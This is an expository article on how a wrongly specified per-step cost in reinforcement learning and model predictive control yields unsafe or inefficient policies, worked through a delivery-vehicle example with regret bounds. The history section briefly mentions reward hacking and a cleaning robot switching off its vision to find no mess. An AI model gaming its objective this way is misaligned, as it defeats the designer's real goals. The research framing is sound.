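# Stage-cost misspecification in reinforcement learning: how a wrong per-step cost produces unsafe or inefficient policies

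## Stage costs, values and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision, it receives a number. Control engineers, who work on similar problems in aircraft and industrial plants, call that number a stage cost, meaning the cost of taking one action in one situation at one time step. The program adjusts its behaviour to try to keep the sum of these costs low.

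Someone has to specify the stage costs, and can get them wrong. Stage-cost misspecification is any difference between the cost a learner receives and the cost that would express what its designer wants. This error alone can produce an unsafe or inefficient policy. A learner controlling a vehicle may have plenty of data, predict the total cost of every course of action exactly, and choose the one with the lowest total, yet still run somebody over or stay in the depot all day.

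### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which describes step-by-step choice under uncertainty. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) formulates it in terms of costs, and this section follows its definitions, with c for the stage cost. The example is a delivery vehicle.

The state, s ∈ S, is a description of the present situation complete enough that the past adds nothing to it: where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving, what is on the road ahead. An action, a ∈ A, is one of the things the vehicle can do there. State and action together fix the odds of each possible next state s′, and a draw from those odds is a transition:

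s′ ~ P(· | s, a)

The stage cost c(s, a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s. It can be infinite, which is one way to forbid an action in a given state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a cost incurred t steps from now by γᵗ, so later costs count for less. At γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. At γ = 1, the learner adds up the costs without discounting.

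A policy is a rule for acting. It gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action, π(a | s). Fix a policy and a starting state, and the expected total of all future charges follows. That total is the value function:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

(The word "value" misleads a little here, since a high value is bad.) The action-value function Q makes the same calculation with the first action chosen freely and the policy in charge afterwards:

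Q^π(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ V^π(s′) ]

The best policy takes, in each state, an action whose Q is lowest. To find it one needs the Q of the best policy itself, which sounds circular. Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, from the 1950s, breaks the circle with the observation that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal. Written out, this is the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

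In words, the total cost of an action is its stage cost plus the discounted cost of acting optimally from the next state. When γ is below 1, a computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess at Q and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This procedure requires the transition probabilities, but Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, does not. After each real or simulated step, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards the stage cost it has just received plus γ times its lowest Q estimate for the next state. With a finite set of states and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on Q* if the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

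In both methods c is an input. Neither contains any step that could reveal a wrong c.

### Costs and rewards are one problem

Most of the reinforcement-learning literature maximises rewards. Control engineers minimise costs. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial for both camps, put the two conventions side by side, and the whole conversion is a minus sign:

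r(s, a) = −c(s, a)

The sum of rewards is then the negative of the sum of costs, and a bonus of 10 for arriving is a stage cost of −10. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) both include a dictionary of terms.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy minimises the cost if and only if it maximises the negated cost, provided the objective is linear in the sequence of step costs. Plain sums, discounted sums, long-run averages and their expectations all meet this condition. The equivalence holds because multiplying by −1 reverses every inequality.

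In the same paper, Georgiev and colleagues complain that the two conventions encourage different habits. Costs tend to stand for something physical, such as time, energy or money. Rewards, which originated in animal conditioning, tempt designers to invent incentives and adjust them until the robot behaves as intended. They recommend that designers specify a "truecost", their term for a cost that maps directly onto physical or financial quantities, and not adjust it.

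They may well be right as a matter of habit, but the cost convention gives no protection by itself. The classic cost in control theory, that of the linear-quadratic regulator, adds a penalty for straying from a target to a penalty for effort, with two matrices chosen by the designer to weight them. Vernade and colleagues show that the optimal cost-to-go falls at each step by exactly the stage cost incurred, which lets the engineer certify stability. This result holds even when the weights are badly chosen.

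### A delivery trip

Suppose the vehicle has to take a parcel across town. Each step on the road costs 1. A short route takes 10 steps and has a 1% chance of a collision, and a long route takes 20 steps and has a 0.01% chance. The vehicle can also stay parked, which costs a flat 100 for the undelivered parcel. The true cost of a collision is 2,000 on top of the steps, which means the designer would accept 2,000 steps of delay to avoid one.

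| Choice | Charge without a collision | Chance of collision | Expected true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 1% | 10 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 30 |
| Long route | 20 | 0.01% | 20 + 0.0001 × 2,000 = 20.2 |
| Stay parked | 100 | none | 100 |

The long route is best. The last column gives the Q-values of the three choices at the depot, and the lowest, 20.2, is the depot's value under the best policy. A policy's regret is its expected true cost minus that of the best policy. The regret is 9.8 for the short route and 79.8 for staying parked.

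The Bellman equation gives the same answers one step at a time. If the whole risk of the short route lies at a crossing on its last step, the value just before the crossing is 1 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 21. One step earlier it is 1 + 21 = 22, and so on back to 30 at the depot. A danger on the tenth step therefore affects the choice the vehicle makes at the start, and so does any error in the cost assigned to that danger.

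The trip is undiscounted (γ = 1). Its total cost is finite without discounting because the trip ends, and adding a discount can change which policy is optimal, as an example from Georgiev and colleagues shows. A robot stands at position 0 on a line and wants to reach position 5, and a step taken from position x has a cost of x + 1. Walking to the goal has a total cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall at position 0 has a cost of 1 per step forever, so its undiscounted total is infinite. At γ = 0.9, however, pushing forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while walking has a discounted cost of about 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay at the wall. A discount factor of 0.9 is not unusual. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that discounting is a dangerous departure from the true cost in robotics, though they allow that a careful choice of γ could avoid this particular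 problem.

### The true cost and the specified cost

So far the cost of a collision has been given as 2,000, but in practice nobody gives the learner that number. The true cost c would express what the designer wants. The specified cost ĉ is what the designer programs, or what a second program infers from human judgements. The learner receives only ĉ. In papers that work with rewards, the corresponding terms are usually "true reward" and "proxy reward".

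The true cost is hard to specify because designers can check only the situations they think of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that a Markov decision process defines optimal behaviour for a given reward but does not describe where the reward comes from. A person chooses it, and checks that the robot behaves well only in the situations she has thought of. In their example, an engineer tests a robot on grass and dirt paths. A cost that ignores lava and one that penalises it produce identical behaviour in all her tests, so she cannot tell from them which one she has written.

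Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue more generally that human preferences are too complex to codify, so every designer ends up with a proxy. If the designer conveys what she wants in a message of k bits, the proxy built from that message can carry at most k bits of information about the true reward, whether the message is a formula or a set of human choices between pairs of outcomes.

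Many costs are easy to write down, as Georgiev and colleagues argue. For a path-planning problem with no obstacles, time seems sufficient. In the delivery trip, time accounts for the steps, but the designer also has to choose a rate of exchange between minutes and injuries, because no instrument can measure it. The designer also has to remember to include cyclists, flower beds and everything else a vehicle can damage.

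Designers also depart from the true cost on purpose. In model predictive control, a planner simulates some steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The cost has to suit the numerical solver, and Reiter and colleagues note that engineers may therefore substitute a more tractable function for the true cost. *MPC4RL* (2025), which describes a software package for tuning such planners by reinforcement learning, also warns that the planner's stage cost need not match the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Singh and co-workers with observing in 2010 that an agent of limited ability may perform better on the designer's objective when it pursues a different one.

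Misspecification matters when it changes which policy is best, and not every difference between ĉ and c does. If ĉ is twice c, for example, the specified cost is wrong everywhere, but the best policy is the same.

### How the concern took shape

The worry that a badly specified objective will produce unwanted results is as old as the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food. Artificial intelligence researchers long expressed it through cautionary tales, such as the vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook that dumps out its dust in order to collect it again. In 2010, Singh and co-workers formalized the designer's side of the problem as choosing a reward for an agent to pursue.

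Public debate in the following years was mostly about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, aimed to connect the subject to ordinary machine learning. In the announcement post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper is about accidents, where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because crossing the room directly is quicker, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

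The paper's lasting contribution was its classification of accidents by where the design process failed. In the first class, the designer has written down the wrong objective, so optimising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In the second, the designer can recognise the right objective but cannot practically evaluate it often, and the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. In the third, the objective is correct, but poor data or an inadequate model causes the accident. Ortega and Maini proposed a different division in 2018, into specification, robustness and assurance, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises. That division also gives wrong objectives their own category.

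*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines three problems from the 2016 scheme in real deployments and argues that current frameworks miss important parts of what goes wrong. Marklund and colleagues observe that most published examples of reward hacking (scoring better on the specified cost while doing worse on the true one) have been harmless, and ask under what conditions reward hacking would become harmful.

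### Three sources of a bad policy

A planner's objective shows the places where error can enter. Looking N steps ahead from the present state, model predictive control chooses actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} to minimise

Σₖ γᵏ ĉ(xₖ, uₖ) + γᴺ V̄(x_N), with xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

Here ĉ is the specified cost, f is the planner's model of how the world responds, and V̄ is the terminal value, an estimate of everything that comes after step N. Reiter and colleagues treat all three as approximations, so a bad policy can come from an error in any of them.

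Any of three errors can send the delivery vehicle down the short route. First, the designer may have assigned the wrong cost to a collision. Second, the collision cost may be correct, at 2,000, but the learner may have driven the short route only fifty times. There is a 60% chance that fifty trips pass without a crash, in which case the learner estimates the route's cost at 10 when the exact figure is 30. This is a value-estimation error, the difference between a learner's estimate and the exact value under the cost it was given. Third, the collision cost and the arithmetic may both be correct, but the planner's model may put the collision risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, so that the route appears to cost 12.

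More driving would fix the second vehicle's problem, and better measurement would fix the third's. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (2024) notes that a policy computed from an approximate model typically fails to match the true optimum, and identifies which models would make it match. Data can help with that kind of error. Misspecification is the first vehicle's problem, which more data can't fix. The vehicle could make a million trips, learn the collision rate to four decimal places, and still take the short route.

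The separation is less clear in real systems than in theory. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) deliberately alters the stage and terminal costs so that a planner with a faulty model still arrives at roughly the right values. The altered costs offset the model's error, so restoring the original costs without fixing the model would make the policy worse.

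## How a wrong cost produces a wrong action when the values are right

Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle specifies the cost of a collision as 500 instead of 2,000. She gets everything else right, and the learner has made so many simulated trips that it has both collision rates exactly. At the depot it computes these totals:

| Choice | Exact value under the specified cost | Expected true cost |
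|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 15 | 30 |
| Long route | 20 + 0.0001 × 500 = 20.05 | 20.2 |
| Stay parked | 100 | 100 |

The lowest total is 15, so the vehicle takes the short route. Its value-estimation error is zero, because the short route costs 15 on average when a collision costs 500. Its regret is 9.8 per trip, nearly half the cost of a good trip.

A second learner has the correct collision cost but estimates the short route's cost at 18, which is 12 too low. Since 18 is less than 20.2, it also takes the short route, with the same regret of 9.8. An observer watching the two vehicles could not tell which learner had the wrong collision cost and which had the poor estimate.

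The two learners diverge with more driving. The second keeps taking the short route because its estimate for that route is too low, so every trip adds evidence that can correct the estimate. The evidence is noisy because a trip usually costs 10 but one time in a hundred costs 2,010. After 1,600 trips, though, the standard error of the average is about 5, and the chance of an average of 18 or lower is below 1%. (Those trips include about sixteen collisions, which is one reason people train such learners in simulators.) As the estimate rises towards 30, it passes 20.2 and the vehicle changes route. The first learner's average is still close to 15 after the same number of trips.

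### Splitting the regret into three differences

A little algebra shows where each learner's 9.8 comes from. Write V_c for an expected total under the true cost and V_ĉ for one under the specified cost. Let π̂ be the policy the learner ends up with and π* the one that is truly best. Adding and subtracting the two specified totals gives

regret = [V_c(π̂) − V_ĉ(π̂)] + [V_ĉ(π̂) − V_ĉ(π*)] + [V_ĉ(π*) − V_c(π*)]

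The first bracketed term is how much the specified cost understates the learned policy's true cost. The second is how much the learned policy's cost exceeds that of π* under the specified cost. The third is how much the specified cost overstates the true cost of π*.

| Difference | Collision specified as 500, exact values | Collision specified as 2,000, short route estimated at 18 |
|---|---|---|
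| Undercharge on the short route | 30 − 15 = 15 | 0 |
| Excess of short over long, at the specified cost | 15 − 20.05 = −5.05 | 30 − 20.2 = 9.8 |
| Overcharge on the long route | 20.05 − 20.2 = −0.15 | 0 |
| Regret | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The misspecified learner has a negative excess, meaning that its policy scores better than the best policy under its own stage cost. All of its regret comes from the undercharge, the amount by which that stage cost understates the true cost. The other learner has the correct stage costs, so all of its regret is excess, which data can remove.

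The same split gives a general bound. Suppose the specified cost is within ε of the true cost for every state and action, and the learner's Q-estimates are within η of the exact Q-values under the specified cost.

The undercharge is the difference between one policy's total discounted cost under the true stage cost and under the wrong one. The vehicle goes through the same states with the same probabilities in both cases, so only the per-step costs differ. After discounting, they differ by at most ε now, γε one step later, γ²ε the step after that, and so on, so the undercharge is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). The same argument gives the same limit for the overcharge.

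The excess depends on η. The learner picks the action with the lowest estimate. That estimate can be η too low, and the estimate for the best action can be η too high, so the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to 2η. A learner that makes this mistake at every step loses at most 2η(1 + γ + γ² + …), or 2η/(1 − γ), against the best policy for the specified cost. The truly best policy π* cannot do better than that one under the specified cost, so the excess has the same limit. Altogether:

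regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + 2η/(1 − γ)

Published results bound the loss from both value errors and cost errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a short proof of a 1994 result by Singh and Yee for a learner that has estimates of V rather than Q. The loss is at most 2γη/(1 − γ), with the extra γ because a wrong V enters only from the next state onwards. At γ = 0.99, the bound for a 1% error is 198%, which the survey calls "pessimistic but finite". *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer who solves an approximate problem exactly and then uses the solution in the real one. When only the cost is wrong, one of the paper's bounds reduces to 2ε/(1 − γ). When the transitions are wrong too, the bound adds to ε the product of γ, the distance between the two transition laws, and a measure of how much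 the value function varies from state to state. An error in the transitions therefore adds little to the bound if all the possible next states have similar values, but the cost error counts in full even then.

The bound multiplies ε and η by the same factor, which is a little misleading because, under the conditions for Q-learning's convergence, η goes to zero as the learner gathers data, while ε stays where the designer left it. If an ordinary step costs 1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and η = 0, then every per-step cost is within 0.1 of its correct value and the learner makes no error of its own, but the regret can still be as high as 0.2/0.01 = 20, the cost of twenty ordinary steps.

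An example with one state and two buttons reaches that limit. Pressing either button returns the machine to the same state. Button A has a true cost of 2ε per press and button B has a true cost of zero, but the designer specifies ε for both, so each specified cost is wrong by exactly ε. Under the specified cost, the buttons tie at a total discounted cost of ε/(1 − γ). A learner that breaks the tie in favour of A incurs a true total of 2ε/(1 − γ), while B would have incurred zero. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the totals are 20 for A and 0 for B.

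This result hardly depends on an unlucky tie. Suppose A truly costs 0.19 but has a specified cost of 0.09, while B truly costs 0 but has a specified cost of 0.1. Both errors are still 0.1, but the learner now strictly prefers A, and its regret is 19. No proof can therefore shrink the cost term in general. A tighter bound requires knowing more about the error than its maximum size.

### Rare events and average errors

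The maximum error is useless for the delivery vehicle because the bound it gives is too large. The collision cost is wrong by 1,500, so ε is 1,500, and at γ = 0.99 the bound would be 300,000. The average error has the opposite defect, since it can be tiny even when the cost makes the vehicle take the wrong road.

Suppose she has a log of 1,000 trips by careful human drivers, who take the long route, and asks a safety panel to assign a cost to every step so that she can compare the panel's costs with the specified ones. There is a 90% chance that the log contains no collisions, in which case the two sets of costs agree on every step. If the log were enormous and contained collisions at exactly their true rate, the average error on the long route would still be only 0.0001 × 1,500 = 0.15 per trip, less than 1% of the true cost. On the short route, which is not in the log, the same error averages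 15 per trip, half of the true cost.

The occupancy measure makes this precise. It counts how often, with discounting, a policy π visits each pair of state and action. If d(s, a) is that count, then

V_c(π) − V_ĉ(π) = Σ d(s, a) · [c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a)]

with the sum running over all pairs. An average over a log uses the drivers' counts. The undercharge in the regret uses the learned policy's counts, and the learner selects that policy for its low specified cost, which favours exactly the pairs that the designer has underpriced. Here the short route visits the collision state a hundred times as often as the long one.

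A test of average error can miss a large error in the cost of a rare event. The long route has one collision in 10,000 trips of 20 steps, or one in 200,000 steps. A test that allows an average error of 0.01 per step, 1% of the cost of a step, would allow an error of 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 on each collision, so a cost function that assigns no cost to collisions would pass. The same arithmetic applies to costs that a program infers from human judgements.

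Bozkurt and colleagues take an approach between the maximum and the average. They divide the loss in each state by a weight w(s), which the analyst lets grow where costs are high, and bound the ratio. In their main example, a shop can hold up to 500 units of stock. Holding a unit overnight costs 4.0, but the approximate problem uses 3.8 and also forecasts too much demand. The holding charge is therefore wrong by 100 when the shop is full and by 0.4 when it holds two units. Under the policy that is optimal for the approximate problem, the shop restocks to two units, and after an initial period the stock stays between −8 and 2 (negative numbers are unfilled orders). Errors about a full shop have little effect in that range, and the weighted bounds there are substantially tighter than the uniform ones. The method requires that the policies in question not drift into heavily weighted states so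 fast that the weight grows faster than discounting reduces it. The analyst must also choose the weights, which Bozkurt and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors change the numbers and leave the best policy alone. If the specified cost is α₁c + α₂ with α₁ positive, and the task never ends, then every policy's total becomes

α₁V(π) + α₂/(1 − γ)

Each total stretches by the same factor and moves by the same amount, so the ranking of policies survives. A designer who writes pence where she meant pounds makes an error of 99 times the cost at every step and incurs no regret. The constant α₂ is safe only because the task goes on forever. In a task that ends, it also rewards or penalises the length of the episode, and the policy may change. (Potential-based shaping, another harmless change, belongs with progress bonuses.)

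The raw difference between two cost functions is therefore a poor measure of misspecification. Suppose the true cost c is between 0 and 1 and the specified cost is 2c + 1. They differ by up to 2, so at γ = 0.99 the bound on regret is 400, but the actual regret is zero. To correct for this, Bozkurt and colleagues first find the α₁ and α₂ that bring α₁c + α₂ closest to the specified cost, then put the remaining error, divided by α₁, into the bound.

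Small errors are also harmless when the best action is better than the others by a large enough margin. The action gap in a state is the Q-value of the next-best action minus that of the best. An error of at most ε per step changes every Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ). If every gap is larger than 2ε/(1 − γ), the best action in each state stays the best, and the regret is zero. Estimation error raises this threshold by 2η.

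At the depot, the long route's total is 9.8 lower than the short route's when the collision cost is correctly set at 2,000. Setting it at 500 lowers the short route's total by 15 and the long route's by only 0.15, which reverses their order. Had the designer set it at 1,500, an error of 500, the totals would have been 25 for the short route and 20.15 for the long one, and their order would not have changed.

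In long tasks the gap condition is hard to meet. The gap is the extra total cost of taking one wrong action and then behaving perfectly, and it is often small. For example, a vehicle that idles for one step and then carries on adds a cost of only 1. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the condition demands gaps of more than 20. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, have no gap, because an angle very close to the best one adds very little cost. Every error then shifts the policy somewhat, though the damage may be slight. If the true total cost is (u − 1)² for steering angle u and the specified total is (u − 1.1)², the learner steers 0.1 off and adds 0.01 to the true cost.

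A policy can still be good when the condition fails. Only differences between options decide the choice, so errors that affect the competing options about equally cancel out. Even an unreliable cost can rule out some actions. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) proves this for a wrong transition model. The actions whose approximate value lies within a certain margin of the best always include one that is near-optimal in reality, so a learner can confine its search to those. The same argument applies to costs. A designer who trusts her totals only to within 15 cannot choose between the short route at 15 and the alternative at 20.05. She can still rule out staying in the depot at 100, because even if its true total were 85 and the short route's were 30, the short route would be better.

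### How far ahead to plan with a wrong cost

In model predictive control, the designer also chooses the horizon N. The planner scores the first N steps with the stage cost and everything after them with the terminal value V̄.

Assume for now that the planner's model of the world is exact, that each stage cost is within ε of the truth, and that V̄ is within δ of the true optimal value. The N stage costs contribute an error of at most ε(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹), and the terminal value contributes at most γᴺδ. The planner's error in judging an action is thus at most

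ε(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) + γᴺδ

This is a weighted average of two numbers, ε/(1 − γ) and δ. At N = 0 all the weight is on δ, and as N grows the weight passes to ε/(1 − γ). So a longer horizon tightens the bound only if δ is greater than ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the dividing line is at 2:

| Terminal error δ | N = 1 | N = 20 | N without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 2 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 4.87 | 2 |

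In the upper row, the terminal value is perfect, so each additional step in the horizon replaces part of that correct value with a wrong stage cost. A longer horizon helps in the lower row, which is what engineers usually expect, since the terminal value is usually the crudest part of the planner.

The delivery trip is a stark example of the upper row. Suppose the planner has a collision cost of 500, a perfect terminal value and no discounting. The short route's danger lies at a crossing on its tenth step. With a horizon of nine steps, the planner evaluates the short route at 30, which is 9 for the steps plus a terminal value of 21 just before the crossing. It chooses the long route, which comes to 20.2. With a horizon of ten steps, the planner uses the specified cost for the crossing, evaluates the short route at 15, and takes that route instead. The extra step of lookahead raises the designer's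 cost by 9.8 per trip.

A perfect terminal value is unrealistic, and a designer who had one could have derived the right collision cost from it. But if the terminal value has been fitted to real outcomes, including accidents, and the stage cost was written down quickly, the terminal value may well be the more trustworthy of the two.

The formula bounds the error in judging one action, not the regret. A short horizon keeps that error small, but the planner can repeat it at every step. In the machine with two buttons, the buttons still tie for a planner with a horizon of one and a perfect terminal value, so the regret can still reach 2ε/(1 − γ), or 4 with the numbers in the table. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sums the repeated losses for a planner that looks one step ahead. If only the cost and the terminal value are wrong, its bound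 is 2(ε + γδ)/(1 − γ), which is the formula above at N = 1, doubled and added up over all steps. An inexact model adds a term that grows with the spread between the highest and lowest values.

Over a long horizon, model errors can compound in a way that cost errors do not. If the model misplaces the vehicle by a metre at the first step, its prediction for the second step starts from the wrong place, and the error can multiply. A wrong cost at one step does not make the next step's cost any more wrong. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) considers a planner with the right quadratic cost and a wrong model. The paper reports that earlier guarantees generally weaken as the horizon grows and fail when it is infinite, while its own guarantees hold for every horizon. The proof splits the sum of costs at an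 intermediate step. It bounds the accumulated error before the split and uses stability after it, because a stabilising controller drives the system towards its target, where the remaining costs are small. The proof assumes that the model is exact at the target and that its error grows at most in proportion to the size of the state and the control.

Proportional errors are also the less harmful kind for costs. Suppose all costs are non-negative and the specified cost is always within a fraction θ of the true cost. Then every policy's specified total is within the same fraction of its true total, for any horizon and with or without discounting. The policy that minimises the specified total therefore has a true total of at most (1 + θ)/(1 − θ) times the lowest possible one. If every cost is right to within 10%, the policy's true total is at most about 22% above the lowest possible. If a collision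 cost is wrong by 75%, the guarantee is a weak one, a factor of seven, although the actual factor on the delivery trip is about one and a half.

### A false cost that repairs a false model

Everything so far has treated the true cost as the thing to aim for. For a planner with a faulty model, this is not even the right aim. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a planner with a wrong model can still produce the truly optimal policy if somebody alters its stage cost in a particular way. The altered cost is

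c_alt(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E_model[ V*(s′) ]

where Q* and V* are the optimal values in the real world under the true cost, and the expectation uses the planner's own faulty predictions. The planner also needs V* as its terminal value. Its first action is then optimal for any horizon N, and its values are exact as well.

To see why, add up the altered costs along a plan. Each step contributes the real value of its action and subtracts the value of the state that the model predicts next, and most of these terms cancel against their neighbours. What remains is

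Q*(s, a₀) + E_model[ Σₖ γᵏ ( Q*(sₖ, aₖ) − V*(sₖ) ) ], with k running from 1 to N − 1

Each bracket in the sum is the extra cost of a later action over the best one in that state. It is never negative, and it is zero for an optimal action. The faulty model determines which states appear in the sum, but the planner can make every bracket zero by choosing optimal actions in those states. That leaves Q*(s, a₀), which the planner minimises by choosing the truly best first action.

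The vehicle's model in the earlier example understates the collision risk, so it gives the short route a total cost of 12 instead of 30. At the crossing, the true value of driving on is 21. The model predicts a collision with probability 0.001, so its expected value for the next state is 2. The altered stage cost for that step is therefore 21 − 2 = 19, instead of the true stage cost of 1. The short route's total cost is then 9 + 19 + 2 = 30, so the vehicle takes the long route.

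The cost of 19 at the crossing corrects for the model's underestimate of the collision risk. It doesn't match any real cost there, and it works only with that model. Suppose an engineer later corrects the collision risk in the model but leaves the 19 in place. The planner then calculates the short route's cost as 9 + 19 + 20 = 48. If roadworks have lengthened the long route to 40 steps, with a true cost of 40.2, the planner takes the long route, although the short route's true cost is only 30.

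The theorem holds only if V* has a finite expectation in every state that the model predicts under the optimal policy. If the model wrongly predicts that good driving leads into a forbidden zone of infinite cost, the cancellation fails. A planner with an infinite horizon can omit the terminal value only if the discounted value of the predicted state shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The theorem still holds when the real system is random and the model is deterministic, as is usual in practice. If the model is exact, the altered cost equals the true cost.

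The theorem shows that a suitable cost exists, but computing it requires Q*, and anyone who has Q* can read the best action from it without a planner. Gros and Zanon therefore give the planner adjustable stage costs, terminal costs and constraints, start from the original cost as a reasonable guess, and use reinforcement learning to adjust the parameters to lower the cost that the real system incurs. They prefer this to training a neural network because a planner's behaviour is much easier to certify with control theory.

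A planner with a perfect model may still benefit from a false cost, because a finite horizon can itself make a plan suboptimal. To address this, Beckenbach, Osinenko and Streif (2019), in *Model predictive control with stage cost shaping inspired by reinforcement learning*, multiply each of the N stage costs by its own coefficient and update the coefficients during operation with a rule from Q-learning. This changes the relative weights of the costs instead of harmlessly rescaling the whole objective, because the coefficients can differ from step to step and the terminal cost keeps its old weight. A constraint on the coefficients preserves stability. The starting coefficients can severely affect performance, and the paper has no rule for choosing them.

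Several later papers keep the true stage cost and study what is required of the model. *Data-Driven Predictive Control and MPC* (2024) and *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) show that it is enough for the value of the predicted state to differ from the real expected value of the next state by the same constant for every state and action. This condition does not require the model to fit the data closely. Engineers often fit a model to the average next state, which can be badly misleading. If gusts push a vehicle a metre to the left or right with equal odds, the average outcome is the middle of the lane, even when the vehicle would end up in a ditch either way.

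*Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* gives the weakest possible requirement, which is that the planner's lowest-valued actions in each state are the truly best ones. The values themselves need not match. For example, a second way to repair the vehicle with the optimistic model is to leave the crossing unchanged and raise the collision cost to 20,000. The short route then comes to 10 + 0.001 × 20,000 = 30 and the long one to 20 + 0.0001 × 20,000 = 22. The planner correctly chooses the long route, even though its model, cost and values are all wrong (the long route's value should be 20.2). The same paper finds that models fitted to the average are at least locally optimal in two restricted classes of smooth problems, and that even local optimality is not guaranteed outside those classes.

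In 2025, *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* returned to the altered cost, this time for industrial processes. It assumes a bounded model error, a smooth value function and a discount factor close to 1. Its version of the theorem seems to establish less than it states. The first step of the plan keeps its original cost, and the value of the next state comes from the faulty model, so the total equals the real Q-value only if the model gets that state's value right. At the crossing, the formula would give 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 21. The method does not depend on the theorem, because the paper concedes that nobody knows the altered cost in advance and tunes the planner's parameters by the performance of the running system. It adds that in real applications the adjustable cost is often too simple to capture the optimal policy. A year later,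 Moldenhauer and colleagues leave the cost unchanged and calculate how much model error a planner can tolerate.

Reiter and colleagues use separate symbols for the environment's cost and the planner's, and the theorem shows that good practice may require the two to differ. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a planner by comparing them line by line would object to the 19 at the crossing and accept the 1 that sends the vehicle across it. Reviewers therefore have to judge the planner's cost by the policy it produces. They can run the vehicle, or a simulator they trust more than the planner's model, and add up the true cost of the trips.

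That test and the tuning both need the true cost. Gros and Zanon's method corrects a planner's cost against the cost that the engineer records on the real system, and it assumes this recorded cost is correct. If the engineer records 500 for each collision, the planner will take the short route even when the method has perfectly compensated for its wrong model.

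## Penalties for harm that are too small or too large

If the designer sets the collision cost to K, the short route costs the delivery vehicle 10 + 0.01K and the long route costs 20 + 0.0001K. The two are equal when K is about 1,010, so the vehicle takes the short route at any lower value, such as 500. Staying parked costs 100 whatever K is, so it is better than the long route once K exceeds 800,000.

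| Specified collision cost | Optimal choice under that cost | Regret per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,010 | Short route | 9.8 |
| Between 1,010 and 800,000 | Long route | 0 |
| Above 800,000 | Stay parked | 79.8 |

At K = 1,000,000, for example, the long route has a specified cost of 20 + 100 = 120, so a learner with exact values leaves the vehicle in the depot. That choice is optimal under the specified cost, just as the short route is optimal at K = 500. Under the designer's true cost, staying in the depot does about eight times as much damage per trip as taking the short route.

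The true figure of 2,000 lies near the bottom of the harmless range. The designer can overstate it by a factor of 400 without changing what the vehicle does, but if she halves it, the vehicle takes the short route. Guessing high is therefore better on this map, but it can fail when the map changes. While all the roads are open, a vehicle with a collision cost of 10,000 behaves exactly as it would at 2,000, so no test can reveal the error. If roadworks then close the long route, the vehicle must choose between the short route and the depot, and the choice changes at K = 9,000. At 10,000, the vehicle stays parked at a true cost of 100, when the short route would cost 30.

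The collision penalty K determines how much collision risk the vehicle will take to save one step. At K = 500, it will take up to a 0.2% chance of a collision. Researchers can calculate the same figure for published driving rewards.

### States from which failure can still be avoided

Many engineers don't want to weigh collisions against time at all, so they put a very large penalty on failure and hope that it will work as a prohibition. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when it does.

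Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian so fast that no action can prevent a collision. The car is already outside the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A safe policy has to keep the system inside the kernel, but the designer usually knows only which states count as failures, not where the kernel ends.

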